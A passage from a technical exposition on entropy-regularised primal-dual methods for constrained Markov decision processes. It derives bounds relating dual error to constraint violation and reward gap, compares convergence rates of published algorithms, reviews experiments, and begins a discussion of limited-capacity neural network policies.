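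### The reward gap follows from an identity

The reward gap needs no separate estimate. By definition of the maximiser,

D(λ) = V_τ(π_λ) + λs

Strong duality says that the minimum of D equals V_τ(π⋆_τ). It still holds with the entropy bonus, because the discounted entropy is a concave function of the visitation frequencies. The regularised problem is therefore a concave maximisation in those frequencies, and the Slater condition rules out a duality gap. Subtracting D(λ) from its minimum gives −ε on one side and V_τ(π⋆_τ) − V_τ(π_λ) − λs on the other, so

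**regularised reward gap = λs − ε**

This is an equation, with no constants to estimate. What it implies depends on the sign of the slack.

If the policy violates the constraint, then s = −v and the gap is −(λv + ε). This gap is negative, so the policy earns more regularised reward than π⋆_τ, by at most λ√(2ℓε) + ε.

If the policy has positive slack, the gap is λs − ε. To bound it, we step in the other direction and lower λ by s/ℓ. As long as the result is not negative, the same calculation as for the previous bound gives s ≤ √(2ℓε), so the gap is at most λ√(2ℓε) − ε.

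When λ is smaller than s/ℓ, the full step would take it below zero. The minimum of D covers only non-negative multipliers, so the argument no longer works there. Stop at zero instead:

D(0) ≤ D(λ) − λs + (ℓ/2)λ²

Since ℓλ is less than s, the last term is less than λs/2, and D falls by at least λs/2. D can fall by at most ε, so λs ≤ 2ε and the reward gap is at most ε. The slack may be large in this case, but λ is so small that the slack reduces the reward only a little.

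Taking all cases together,

−λ√(2ℓε) − ε ≤ regularised reward gap ≤ max( λ√(2ℓε) − ε, ε )

If a training method keeps λ inside the interval given by the Slater margin, the factor λ in these limits also stays bounded. Entropy adds to the attainable reward, so the upper end of the interval must be slightly larger. Setting it to (1 + τ ln|A|)/(1 − γ) divided by the margin is enough.

### Constraints that do not bind

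If the policy that maximises V_τ alone exceeds the threshold with slack s₀ > 0, then λ⋆ = 0. Since D is convex, its slope at any λ ≥ 0 is at least s₀, so every Lagrangian maximiser satisfies the constraint. Even a poor solution of the dual problem therefore causes no violation, as long as the policy maximises the Lagrangian exactly.

The reward gap also behaves differently. D rises with a slope of at least s₀, so ε ≥ s₀λ and hence λ ≤ ε/s₀. Combining the identity with the bound on D(0) then gives

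regularised reward gap ≤ (ℓ/2) λ² ≤ ℓε² / (2s₀²)

The gap now shrinks with the square of the dual error, much faster than with its square root. Suppose the risky action in the example earns 0.9 and the safe action earns 1, with τ = 0.1 and everything else unchanged. At λ = 0, the policy takes the safe action 73% of the time and has slack 0.231. At λ = 0.01, the dual error is 0.0024, but the reward gap is only about 0.0001.

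With one binding constraint, the slope of D is negative below λ⋆ and positive above it, apart from a possible flat stretch at the minimum. A multiplier that is too low therefore gives a violation and a reward surplus, and one that is too high gives a policy that is too cautious. The maximiser never combines a violation with a positive regularised reward gap. With several constraints it can, because the identity then contains the sum of λᵢsᵢ over the constraints, and unnecessary caution on one constraint can lose more reward than violating another gains.

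### The two-action example in numbers

In the original example, with τ = 0.1 and ℓ = 2.5, D reaches its minimum at λ = 1, where the policy is a coin flip. The following values come from the formula for P(safe) and the identity.

| λ | P(safe) | Dual error ε | Slack | Violation | √(2ℓε) | Regularised reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.269 | 0.0120 | −0.231 | 0.231 | 0.245 | −0.220 |
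| 0.99 | 0.475 | 0.000125 | −0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | −0.025 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.731 | 0.0120 | 0.231 | 0 | 0.245 | 0.242 |

At λ = 0.99 the violation is 0.025, compared with 0.5 without the bonus. The rows for 0.9 and 1.1 have the same dual error, but 0.9 gives an unsafe policy, with a reward gap of −0.9 × 0.231 − 0.012 = −0.220, while 1.1 gives a safe policy that gives up reward, with a gap of 1.1 × 0.231 − 0.012 = 0.242. For the original reward V_r, the gaps are −0.231 and 0.231, and the entropy term accounts for the difference. A user who knows only ε cannot tell which of the two policies training has produced.

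From λ = 0.9 to λ = 0.99 the dual error shrinks by a factor of 96, but the violation shrinks only by a factor of 9. The exact formulas show that this is the square root at work. For λ below 1, write z = (1 − λ)/(2τ). Then

ε = τ ln cosh z and v = ½ tanh z

For small z, ln cosh z is close to z²/2 and tanh z is close to z. The violation and √(2ℓε) are therefore both close to z/2. Their ratio is 0.943 at λ = 0.9 and 0.999 at λ = 0.99, and it tends to 1 as λ approaches 1. Since the violation attains the square-root bound to leading order, an argument that uses only ℓ and ε cannot give a bound with a higher power of ε, or even one with a better constant.

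The bound is useless far from the minimum. Once the dual error ε exceeds τ/2, which is 0.05 here, √(2ℓε) is larger than 0.5, the worst violation any policy in the example can have. So for the bound to be useful, ε has to be small compared with the entropy weight τ, not just compared with the reward.

### Published guarantees for many steps

Ying and colleagues prove the square-root bound by a different route, which first shows that the policy itself is close to π⋆_τ. Their Proposition 3.5 is a quadratic growth property. For every policy π and every λ ≥ 0,

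L(π_λ, λ) − L(π, λ) ≥ [ τd / (2(1 − γ) ln 2) ] ‖π − π_λ‖²

The double bars denote the Euclidean distance between the two tables of action probabilities. The number d is a lower limit on the discounted share of time that any policy spends in any state. The inequality implies that a policy that nearly maximises the Lagrangian must be close to the maximiser, which is false in the original problem.

The proof starts from the fact that the left-hand side equals τ/(1 − γ) times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between π and π_λ, averaged over the states that π visits. The KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and by Pinsker's inequality it is at least a constant times their squared distance. The factor ln 2 comes from the version of the inequality for base-2 logarithms. The divergence here uses natural logarithms, but the proposition still holds, even with 2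 ln 2 replaced by 1, because the differences between two sets of probabilities sum to zero.

Proposition 3.7 converts the dual error into bounds on both gaps. It makes three assumptions:

- The Slater condition holds.
- Strong duality holds for the regularised problem.
- The number d is positive, so every policy visits every state (the coverage assumption).

If the dual error at λ is at most ε, then

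‖π_λ − π⋆_τ‖ ≤ C₁ √ε

violation ≤ ℓ_c C₁ √ε

|regularised reward gap| ≤ 2ε + ℓ_c C₁ C₂ √ε

Ying and colleagues give the constants in their appendix. C₁ is √(2(1 − γ) ln 2/(τd)), and ℓ_c is √|A|/(1 − γ)². C₂ is the Slater limit on the sum of the multipliers. It equals the regularised reward of π⋆_τ minus that of the strictly safe policy, with this difference multiplied by the sum of 1/ζᵢ over the constraints.

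The derivation has four steps:

1. The policy π⋆_τ meets the constraints, so L(π⋆_τ, λ) is at least V_τ(π⋆_τ), the minimum of D. It therefore falls short of L(π_λ, λ) = D(λ) by at most ε.
2. Quadratic growth turns this shortfall into a distance of at most C₁√ε between the two policies. The square root enters here.
3. Safety totals are Lipschitz: they change by at most ℓ_c times the distance between two policies. Since π⋆_τ has no violation, that of π_λ is at most ℓ_c C₁√ε.
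4. The reward bound follows by multiplying the change in slack by the multipliers and adding 2ε. This step requires λ to stay within the Slater limit, which their algorithm enforces after each update.

The coverage assumption is the weak point. It holds if the starting distribution ρ gives every state a positive probability, because d is then at least (1 − γ) times the smallest of these probabilities. With 10,000 states, a uniform start and γ = 0.9, however, this guarantees only d ≥ 0.00001, and a d that small multiplies the bounds by about 316. If training always starts in the same state, d may well be zero. The assumption is especially awkward for safety problems, where a good policy avoids dangerous states altogether.

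Lu and colleagues remove it in their Lemma 1, which needs only the Slater condition. They begin with the same KL formula, applied to π⋆_τ and π_λ, but never convert it into a distance over all states. The difference between the safety totals of two policies is itself a weighted sum over states, and the weights can be the frequencies with which π⋆_τ visits each state. The KL formula has the same weights. States that π⋆_τ never reaches drop out of both expressions, so it does not matter how π_λ behaves there. With the constants from their proof, the result is

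violation ≤ √( 2ε / (τ(1 − γ)³) )

V_r(π⋆) − V_r(π_λ) ≤ √( 2ε / (τ(1 − γ)³) ) + τ ln|A| / (1 − γ)

The reward bound compares π_λ with the best safe policy of the original problem, and its last term is the regularisation bias. The bound has no factor of λ, unlike the bound from the identity, so a small Slater margin does not make it larger.

For one constraint, the violation bound is exactly √(2ℓε), with ℓ the smoothness constant from Lemma 2. The argument using the slope of D and the argument using the distance between policies give the same formula. The following table compares the violation bounds in the two-action example, where γ = 0, d = 1 and τ = 0.1.

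| λ | True violation | √(2ℓε) with exact ℓ | Lu and colleagues | Ying and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.231 | 0.245 | 0.490 | 0.577 |
| 0.99 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.059 |

All three bounds shrink at the same rate. They differ modestly with a single state and a single step, but the general constants grow quickly with the length of the problem. With γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.1, safety totals range from 0 to 10. Under the bound of Lu and colleagues, guaranteeing a violation of at most 0.1, or 1% of that range, requires a dual error of 0.0000005.

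### When the policy is not the exact maximiser

Training also leaves an inner error η, because the algorithm returns a policy π̂ with L(π̂, λ) = D(λ) − η instead of the exact maximiser. Lemma 4 of Lu and colleagues applies the KL argument to π̂ and π_λ. With one constraint, the slacks of these two policies differ by at most √(2η/(τ(1 − γ)³)). Adding this to the bound for π_λ gives

violation of π̂ ≤ (√ε + √η) × √( 2 / (τ(1 − γ)³) )

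The inner error therefore enters through a square root too. The identity changes only slightly. If s is now the slack of π̂, then

regularised reward gap = λs − ε + η

In the two-action example with τ = 0.1, suppose training has found the optimal multiplier, λ = 1, but returns a policy that takes the safe action 40% of the time instead of 50%. The inner error is only 0.002, yet the violation is 0.1, which is within the bound of 0.2. Solving the dual problem very accurately is therefore of little use if the final policy optimisation is rough. The same error also affects training, because the algorithm uses the measured slack of π̂ to estimate the slope of D.

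### Faster dual methods keep the square root

Some dual methods reduce ε much faster than others, especially if D is strongly convex, meaning its slope increases at a rate of at least some σ > 0. For a function that is only convex and smooth, the standard error bound for gradient descent shrinks as 1/T after T steps, or as 1/T² with Nesterov acceleration, a momentum technique. If the function is also strongly convex, the bound shrinks by a constant percentage per step.

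The conversion from ε to the slack remains the same. In fact, strong convexity makes the square root unavoidable. It implies that D lies above a parabola with curvature σ that touches it at λ, and the lowest point of this parabola is D(λ) − s²/(2σ). The minimum of D cannot be lower than that, so ε ≤ s²/(2σ). If λ⋆ is positive, this combines with the earlier bound to give

√(2σε) ≤ |s| ≤ √(2ℓε)

The curvature condition only needs to hold between λ and λ⋆. In the two-action example with τ = 0.1, the second derivative of D is at least 1.97 between λ = 0.9 and λ = 1, so the violation at λ = 0.9 must lie between 0.217 and 0.245. Its true value is 0.231.

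Because of the square root, making the violation bound 100 times smaller requires a dual error ε that is 10,000 times smaller. The number of steps this takes depends on how fast the dual method converges. If ε halves at every step, it takes about 13 more steps, compared with about 7 if the bound were proportional to ε. If ε shrinks as 1/T², it takes 100 times as many steps, compared with 10 times as many for a proportional bound. Ying and colleagues prove that their accelerated method has a dual error of order 1/T² but a reward gap and violation of order 1/T.

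Entropy alone does not make D strongly convex with a useful constant. In the two-action example, its second derivative falls from 2.5 at λ = 1 to 0.0005 at λ = 0. If two constraints are identical, D depends only on the sum of their multipliers and is flat in one direction. Lu and colleagues therefore add a penalty (σ/2)λ² to D. This guarantees strong convexity but pulls the minimiser towards zero, which introduces a violation of order σ.

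Their Lemma 6 bounds both gaps by terms proportional to ℓ|λ − λ⋆|, plus biases due to entropy and the penalty, where λ⋆ now minimises the penalised function. These bounds have no square root because they use the distance between multipliers rather than the dual error. The same holds without the penalty when λ⋆ is positive, because the slack s is zero at λ⋆ and changes at a rate of at most ℓ, so |s| ≤ ℓ|λ − λ⋆|. In the two-action example, this gives 0.25 at λ = 0.9 and 0.025 at λ = 0.99. If a user knows only the dual error ε, strong convexity limits the distance to √(2ε/σ), so the bounds on the gaps again contain a square root.

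An algorithm can bound the distance to λ⋆ by enclosing λ⋆ in a shrinking interval. With a single constraint, it can use bisection. It tests the midpoint, then keeps the upper half if the maximiser there violates the constraint and the lower half if the maximiser has positive slack. Each step halves the interval without requiring strong convexity, provided that the algorithm computes the maximiser accurately enough to get the sign of the slack right. Ying and colleagues use bisection for a single constraint, but they still convert its dual error through √ε. For several constraints, Gladin, Rudenko and colleagues (*Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Process with Linear Convergence*, 2022) combine an entropy-regularised policy optimiser with Vaidya's method, which repeatedly cuts away parts of a region that contains λ⋆. They prove that both the reward gap and the constraint violation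 shrink at a geometric rate. The square root of a geometrically shrinking dual error also shrinks geometrically, so taking it only doubles the number of dual steps these methods need.

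## Setting the regularisation and the number of steps for a target accuracy

A larger entropy weight τ makes the policy respond more smoothly to the multiplier, so a given dual error ε can cause less constraint violation. But it also makes the policy more random, which lowers the true reward. From here on, α denotes the target accuracy for both the reward gap and the constraint violation, not a step size. The two effects balance when τ is proportional to α and the dual error is proportional to α³. Training then takes on the order of 1/α⁴ steps with plain dual descent and 1/α² with faster variants.

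### What the entropy bonus costs

Ying and colleagues bound the loss by comparing the best safe policy π⋆ with π⋆_τ, the best safe policy when the reward includes the bonus:

V_r(π⋆) ≤ V_τ(π⋆) ≤ V_τ(π⋆_τ) ≤ V_r(π⋆_τ) + τ ln|A|/(1 − γ)

The first step holds because entropy is never negative, the second because π⋆_τ maximises V_τ among safe policies, and the third because ln|A|/(1 − γ) is the largest possible entropy. So π⋆_τ loses at most τ ln|A|/(1 − γ) of true reward, and this loss is called the regularisation bias. It affects only the reward, because the bonus leaves the constraint unchanged and π⋆_τ still satisfies it.

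The true loss can be much smaller than the bound. In the two-action example it is zero, because the constraint alone determines the best policy. In the earlier variant, where the risky action earns 0.9 and the safe action earns 1, the constraint does not bind. The loss of reward is then 0.027 for τ = 0.1, against a bound of 0.069, and 0.000005 for τ = 0.01, against a bound of 0.007. In this variant, the loss is close to zero once τ is well below the difference in reward between the two actions.

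The previous section bounded the reward gap by the sum of this bias and a conversion term, √( 2ε / (τ(1 − γ)³) ). As τ grows, the conversion term falls and the bias rises. To keep the bias at order α, τ must be of order α. The conversion term is then of order √(ε/α), so keeping it at order α as well requires ε of order α³. For α = 0.01, ε must be 0.000001, up to constants.

The constants follow from choosing the τ that allows the largest dual error. At that value the bias uses up one third of the target:

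τ = α(1 − γ) / (3 ln|A|)

ε = 2α³(1 − γ)⁴ / (27 ln|A|)

In the two-action example with α = 0.01, this gives τ = 0.0048 and ε = 10⁻⁷. With two actions, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1 (1% of the reward range), τ is again 0.0048 and ε is 10⁻⁸.

The reward and violation targets can differ. The reward target limits τ, and the dual error ε must then be at most on the order of τ times the square of the violation target. Making only the violation target ten times stricter therefore requires a dual error 100 times smaller, while making both targets ten times stricter requires one 1,000 times smaller.

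### Dual descent line by line

Dual descent minimises the dual function D by gradient steps on the multiplier. In the version of Lu and colleagues, λ starts at 0 and each of T rounds has three steps:

1. Run K policy updates for the reward r + λ_t c plus the entropy bonus, starting from the previous round's policy. Call the result π_t.
2. Measure its slack, s_t = V_c(π_t) − b. This is an inexact value for the slope of D, because π_t is not quite the Lagrangian maximiser.
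3. Set λ_{t+1} = λ_t − κs_t, where κ is the step size. If the result leaves the interval from 0 to (2 + 2τ ln|A|)/((1 − γ)ζ), move it to the nearer end.

After the last round, the algorithm averages the multipliers, runs J more policy updates at that average and returns the resulting policy. Unlike averaging policies, this requires storing only one number per constraint and gives the user a single policy. Averaging the multipliers works because D is convex, so D at the average multiplier is at most the average of D over the rounds.

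The policy updates use a regularised form of the natural policy gradient. With the largest step size that the theory allows, each update is

π_{k+1}(a | s) ∝ exp( Q_k(s, a)/τ )

Here Q_k is defined like Q_λ in the previous section, but for the current policy π_k. The Lagrangian maximiser satisfies the same formula with its own Q-values, so the update leaves it unchanged. Cen, Cheng and colleagues (2021) proved in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* that each update multiplies the error in Q by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, a tenfold reduction takes about 22 updates. In a one-step problem, Q does not depend on the policy, so the first update is exact.

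For one constraint and a step size of at most 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the smoothness constant of D, Lemma 3 of Lu and colleagues bounds the dual error at the average multiplier:

ε ≤ λ⋆²/(2κT) + Λ × (average error in the slope)

Λ is the length of the interval for λ. When the slopes are accurate, only the first term matters. Since ℓ is proportional to 1/τ, the largest allowed step gives a dual error of order 1/(τT). Setting this error equal to α³, with τ of order α, gives T of order 1/α⁴. The paper's Theorem 1 gives the same order, with an extra factor of log(1/α) for the policy updates in each round.

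Ying and colleagues reach the target sooner with Nesterov acceleration. Their algorithm measures the slope not at λ_t but at a point further along the direction of the last move,

λ_t + ((t − 1)/(t + 2)) (λ_t − λ_{t−1})

and takes the gradient step from there. The dual error after T rounds is then at most

2ℓ (|λ_0 − λ⋆| + 1)² / (T + 1)²

This is of order 1/(τT²), so T of order 1/α² is enough. The total number of policy updates grows at the same rate, up to logarithmic factors.

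### The inner error passes through two square roots

Each round's policy falls short of the Lagrangian maximum by an inner error η. Lemma 4 of Lu and colleagues, from the previous section, limits the resulting error in the slope to order √(η/τ). The slope error adds a proportional term to the dual error, and converting the dual error into the two gaps takes another square root. So an inner error that persists throughout training enters the final bounds as its fourth root.

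The dual error must be of order α³, so the slope error must be too. With τ of order α, this requires an inner error of order α⁷, which is 10⁻¹⁴ for α = 0.01. An error of order α³ is enough for recovering the final policy, because it passes through only one square root.

The requirement is practical to meet because the policy updates converge geometrically. With γ = 0.9, reducing the error by a factor of 10¹⁴ takes about 300 updates, and starting from the previous round's policy can reduce that number. Halving α adds only a fixed number of updates per round. This calculation assumes the algorithm can compute Q exactly.

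Acceleration makes dual descent more sensitive to slope errors. If every slope is off by up to δ, the bound that Ying and colleagues use for the dual error is of order 1/T² + T²δ² + δ for a fixed τ. The middle term grows with the number of rounds T, so longer training requires more accurate slopes. In plain dual descent, the contribution of a constant slope error does not grow with T.

### Regularising the multiplier as well

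The multiplier penalty (σ/2)λ² of Lu and colleagues, introduced in the previous section, gives the faster rate without acceleration. It changes the third step of the loop to

λ_{t+1} = (1 − κσ) λ_t − κs_t

before the move back into the interval. Every round now also shrinks the multiplier slightly. Let λ_σ be the minimiser of the penalised function. With exact slopes the distance to λ_σ shrinks at least by a factor of exp(−κσ/2) per round. Old slope errors fade at a similar rate, so if every error is at most δ, together they move the multiplier by at most 2δ/σ.

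As the previous section explained, the bounds on both gaps are now proportional to ℓ times this distance, plus biases, and contain no square root of the dual error. The penalty adds its own bias. When λ_σ is positive, the penalised function has zero slope there, so the slack plus σλ_σ is zero and the policy at λ_σ violates the constraint by exactly σλ_σ. In the two-action example with τ = 0.1, this violation is 0.096 for σ = 0.1 and just under 0.01 for σ = 0.01. So σ, like τ, must be of order α.

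The step size κ is of order τ, so κσ is of order α² and the distance shrinks by a constant factor roughly every 1/α² rounds. The required distance is also of order α², so reaching it takes on the order of (1/α²) log(1/α) rounds. This is Theorem 2 of Lu and colleagues. The only remaining square root comes from converting the inner error into a slope error.

For the two-action example, the table shows how many rounds each method needs before its bound guarantees a slack within α of zero or, in the last column, within α of the penalised optimum. The calculations use τ = σ = α and κ = 1/ℓ, with the exact smoothness constant ℓ = 1/(4τ), and start from λ = 0.

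| Target α | Plain dual descent | Nesterov acceleration | Penalised multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 625 | 100 | 160 |
| 0.01 | 6,250,000 | 10,000 | 39,000 |

The penalised optimum itself violates the constraint by almost α, so the last column guarantees a total violation of at most about 2α. The penalised method needs more rounds than the accelerated one, but its update is simpler.

### One policy update per round

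All the counts so far assume that the algorithm nearly solves a reinforcement learning problem in every round. This inner loop is cumbersome, and practitioners usually prefer to update the policy and the multiplier alternately. Lu and colleagues prove that a single policy update per round (K = 1) still works if the multiplier changes slowly enough.

The argument compares the policy with a moving target. When λ changes a little, the Lagrangian maximiser also changes only a little, so the previous policy is still a good starting point. Let Φ_t be the tracking error, a weighted sum of the errors in the Q-values and in the logarithms of the action probabilities. For one constraint, Lemma 9 gives

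Φ_{t+1} ≤ ((1 + γ)/2) × ( Φ_t + 2|λ_{t+1} − λ_t| / (1 − γ)² )

With γ = 0.9, the factor in front of the tracking error is 0.95, so each policy update removes at least 5% of that error, while the change in the multiplier adds an amount of order κ. The two effects eventually balance, leaving a tracking error of order κ.

The step size then follows from four estimates:

1. A tracking error of order κ causes a slope error of order κ/τ.
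2. The slope errors move the multiplier by an amount of order κ/(τσ).
3. Multiplying by ℓ, which is of order 1/τ, gives an error of order κ/(τ²σ) in the two gaps.
4. With τ and σ of order α, this error is κ/α³, so κ must be of order α⁴.

By Theorem 3, the number of rounds is of order 1/(κσ), which is 1/α⁵ apart from logarithmic factors. The single update requires the small step size, whereas the version with accurate inner solutions can use a κ of order α.

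A better starting policy allows larger steps. Near the maximiser, the policy updates converge quadratically, so each one roughly squares the error. Let x be the largest error in the logarithm of any action probability. The policy's shortfall in regularised value is proportional to a KL divergence from the maximiser, and that divergence is at most x²/2. The next update depends on the current policy only through its Q-values, whose errors are proportional to this shortfall. After the update, x is therefore at most γ/(1 − γ) times the square of its old value.

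Squaring reduces the error only if the error starts small enough. With γ = 0.9, the factor γ/(1 − γ) is 9, so the error must start below 1/9. The algorithm therefore begins with a warm start of order log(1/α) policy updates at the initial multiplier. If the multiplier then moves slowly enough, the policy stays in the region of quadratic convergence. In the version without the multiplier penalty, the proof requires κ to be at most τ/7,200 for γ = 0.9 and one constraint.

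With a warm start, the slope error falls from order κ/τ to order (κ/τ)², so a step size of order α^2.5 is small enough and the number of rounds drops to order 1/α^3.5. With K updates per round, the error is squared K times, and Theorem 4 gives a number of rounds of order 1/α^(2 + 3/2^K). The next table shows how the number of policy updates grows, leaving out logarithmic factors.

| Policy updates per round | With multiplier penalty | Without it | With penalty at α = 0.01, constants ignored |
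|---|---|---|---|
| 1, any starting policy | 1/α⁵ | 1/α⁷ | 10,000,000,000 |
| 1, warm start | 1/α^3.5 | 1/α^5.5 | 10,000,000 |
| 2, warm start | 1/α^2.75 | 1/α^4.75 | 320,000 |
| Order log(1/α) | 1/α² | 1/α⁴ | 10,000 |

In theory, a second policy update per round is well worth doing. It doubles the work in each round, but for α = 0.01 it reduces the bound on the number of rounds by a factor of about 30, up to constants. Further updates help less because the exponent is already close to 2.

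### How the single-policy methods compare

In *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, Ding, Wei and colleagues analyse two methods for stabilising the policy and the multiplier without an inner loop. The first adds an entropy bonus and a multiplier penalty of the same strength, updates both variables at once and keeps every action probability above a small minimum. With a regularisation strength of order α² and a step size of order α⁴, it is guaranteed to reach accuracy α after about 1/α⁶ rounds. The guarantee also covers every later policy, while the theorems of Lu and colleagues cover the policy that the algorithm recovers at the end. This difference matters if the agent keeps learning while in use.

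The second method, called optimistic, takes a trial step each round using the previous gradient, measures the gradient at the trial point and then takes the real step using that measurement. It needs no regularisation, so it has no bias, and its number of rounds grows only as log²(1/α). However, the guaranteed rate can be extremely slow. With 20 equally likely starting states, four actions, γ = 0.9, a Slater margin of 1 and the theorem's unspecified constant set to 1, the guaranteed reduction in error is less than one part in 10²⁰ per round. The method converged far faster in the paper's experiments.

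Lu and colleagues compare their rates with those of several other papers. *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues, 2024) regularises only the multiplier. *Last-Iterate Convergence of General Parameterized Policies in Constrained MDPs* (Mondal and Aggarwal, 2026) regularises both variables and allows more general classes of policies. An earlier 2026 paper from Lu and colleagues' group, *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, also uses an inner loop.

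The table gives the order of the number of policy-gradient evaluations, omitting logarithmic factors where a power of 1/α appears. The coverage assumption requires every state to have a positive starting probability.

| Method | Order | Constraints | Coverage assumption | Main caveats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues, accelerated | 1/α² | Several | Yes | Inner loop |
| Ying and colleagues, bisection | log²(1/α) | One | Yes | Inner loop |
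| Gladin and colleagues | log(1/α) | Several | Yes | Inner loop; rate holds only for very small α |
| Ding, Wei and colleagues, regularised | 1/α⁶ | One | Disputed | Must keep action probabilities above a minimum |
| Ding, Wei and colleagues, optimistic | log²(1/α) | One | Yes | Optimal visitation frequencies must be unique; rate can be extremely slow |
| Müller and colleagues | 1/α¹⁰ | Several | No | Episodes of fixed length only |
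| Montenegro and colleagues | 1/α² | Several | Yes | Constants may be unbounded |
| Mondal and Aggarwal | 1/α⁴ | One | No | Needs a condition that common policy classes violate |
| Augmented Lagrangian (early 2026) | 1/α⁶ | Several | Yes | Inner loop |
| Lu and colleagues, accurate inner solutions | 1/α² | Several | No | Inner loop |
| Lu and colleagues, one update | 1/α⁵ | Several | No | Very small multiplier steps |
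| Lu and colleagues, one update and warm start | 1/α^3.5 | Several | No | Needs an accurate first policy |

Three entries differ from those in the comparison by Lu and colleagues, who list both the bisection method and the optimistic method at log(1/α). The original papers prove log²(1/α) for each. Bisection has the extra factor because each step needs its own inner loop. Lu and colleagues also list the coverage assumption for the regularised method of Ding, Wei and colleagues, who write that their method does not need it. None of the constants in their convergence theorem depends on the starting probabilities, which supports this.

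The methods with the fastest orders in the table either need an inner loop or have constants that can be enormous. The warm-started method has the best order among those with no inner loop, no coverage assumption and an explicit rate for policies stored as ordinary tables of action probabilities.

### Experiments

Lu and colleagues first tested the single-update method on their version of the two-action problem, with a threshold of 0.7. They set τ, σ and κ to 0.01, ran 950 rounds and used 50 more policy updates for the final recovery. For comparison, they ran the natural policy gradient method from the section on averaged policies for 1,000 rounds. That method kept oscillating, while both gaps of the new method went to about zero. The gaps cannot reach exactly zero because the multiplier penalty leaves a violation of about 0.01, so the policy at the penalised optimum takes the safe action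 69% of the time instead of 70%.

The theory explains little of this success, because with these settings the bound from the penalty guarantees only a 5% reduction in the distance to the penalised optimum over 950 rounds. A direct calculation shows why the method does better. If λ starts at 0, the policy is almost always risky at first, so λ rises by 0.007 per round and approaches 1 after about 140 rounds. There, the entropy bonus makes D curve sharply, and the remaining distance shrinks by roughly a fifth per round. The bound uses only the weak curvature from the penalty because D may be almost flat elsewhere.

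Lu and colleagues then compared their method with five others on two small simulated environments. In the first, with 21 states and four actions, an agent has to reach a goal without falling into a chasm. In the second, with 25 states and two actions, it moves down a grid towards a treasure while avoiding two landmines. The other methods were the accelerated method of Ying and colleagues, the regularised method of Ding, Wei and colleagues, the method of Müller and colleagues, the augmented Lagrangian method, and *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023), an optimistic method without a known convergence rate. For each method, they searched a grid of settings and kept the one with the smallest reward gap among those with a final constraint violation of at most 0.001.

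The single-update method, warm-started with 50 policy updates, converged fastest in both environments and did not oscillate. The treasure problem is a demanding test of the constraint because its safety total can be at most 10 and the threshold is 9.99, which leaves a Slater margin of at most 0.01. The theoretical interval for λ therefore extends to at least 2,000.

Every run in these experiments started from a uniformly random state, so the coverage assumption held and they did not test the benefit of removing it. The environments are also tiny, and Lu and colleagues leave large control tasks to future work. Tuning each method on the problem it has to solve shows what it can achieve with good settings, but not how easily a user would find those settings.

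An experiment by Ding, Wei and colleagues shows the regularisation bias. They used a step size of 0.1 for all methods and a regularisation strength of 0.08 for the regularised one. The regularised method's early oscillations died down and its final policy met the constraint, but it earned slightly less reward than the optimistic method, which has no such bias. The unregularised natural policy gradient method kept oscillating, and its last policy violated the constraint.

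## When the model cannot represent every policy: neural networks and language models

The bounds so far assume that the learned policy can give any action any probability in any state. A neural network with a fixed number of weights cannot do this. This limit lowers the achievable reward and brings back two problems that earlier sections had solved, namely a duality gap and a Lagrangian maximiser that jumps between unsafe and overcautious policies. The parametrisation gap ν measures how far the network is from representing every policy. The duality gap is at most proportional to ν, but the known general bounds on the constraint violation are proportional to √ν.

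### How strong duality fails over network weights

Strong duality depends on the ability to mix any two policies. A network may have no setting of its weights that produces the mixture, and averaging the weights of two networks can give behaviour unlike either. The region of achievable pairs of safety and reward can then have dents and holes that the touching line passes over.

Suppose that in the two-action example the model can take the safe action with any probability p except those strictly between 0.45 and 0.6. The threshold is still 0.5, so the best safe policy the model can represent has p = 0.6 and earns 0.4. The Lagrangian 1 − p + λ(p − 0.5) has its maximum at p = 0 or p = 1, which the model can still represent. The dual function therefore stays the same, with a minimum of 0.5, so the duality gap is 0.1.

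An entropy bonus does not close the gap. Let D_θ be the dual function with the maximum taken over only the policies the model can represent, and let λ_θ be its minimiser. With τ = 0.1, λ_θ is 1.010, where the policies p = 0.45 and p = 0.6 have the same Lagrangian. Any smaller multiplier gives a violation of at least 0.05, and any larger one gives a slack of at least 0.1. D_θ has a corner at λ_θ, so dual descent can keep alternating between the two policies. The multiplier λ⋆ = 1, which is optimal without the restriction, gives the unsafe policy p = 0.45.

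### An inner error that training cannot remove

*Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro, 2024) bounds the damage from a model's limited capacity by comparing the trained model with the best function of any kind. The setting is supervised learning, where a model minimises one expected loss while keeping others below a limit. The losses are convex in the model's predictions but not in its weights. The loss to be minimised is strongly convex, which makes the unrestricted Lagrangian optimum unique, as the entropy bonus did for policies. The gap ν is the smallest number such that the model can, with suitable weights, come within a distance ν of any function in the unrestricted class.

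Earlier work by Chamon and others had shown that the duality gap is then at most Mν times one plus the sum of the multipliers, where M limits how fast the losses change with the predictions. That result concerns only the optimal value. Elenter and colleagues add a bound on the constraint values of the model that training finds. In the notation used here, let s_θ be the slacks of the model's Lagrangian maximiser at λ_θ, and let s⋆ be those of the unrestricted optimum. Then

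‖s_θ − s⋆‖² ≤ 2ℓKν (1 + √(ℓ/μ))², with K = M(1 + the sum of the multipliers in λ_θ)

Here ℓ is the smoothness constant of the unrestricted dual function D, and μ is its strong convexity constant between λ_θ and λ⋆. The squared error is of order ν, so the error and the violation are both of order √ν.

The proof combines two effects:

1. Restricting the model lowers the dual function by at most Kν. The model can come within ν of the unrestricted maximiser, and the Lagrangian changes by at most K per unit of distance.
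2. At λ_θ, the model's policy therefore falls short of the unrestricted Lagrangian maximum by at most Kν. This shortfall acts like an inner error η, except that more training cannot remove it. It shifts the slacks by at most √(2ℓKν).
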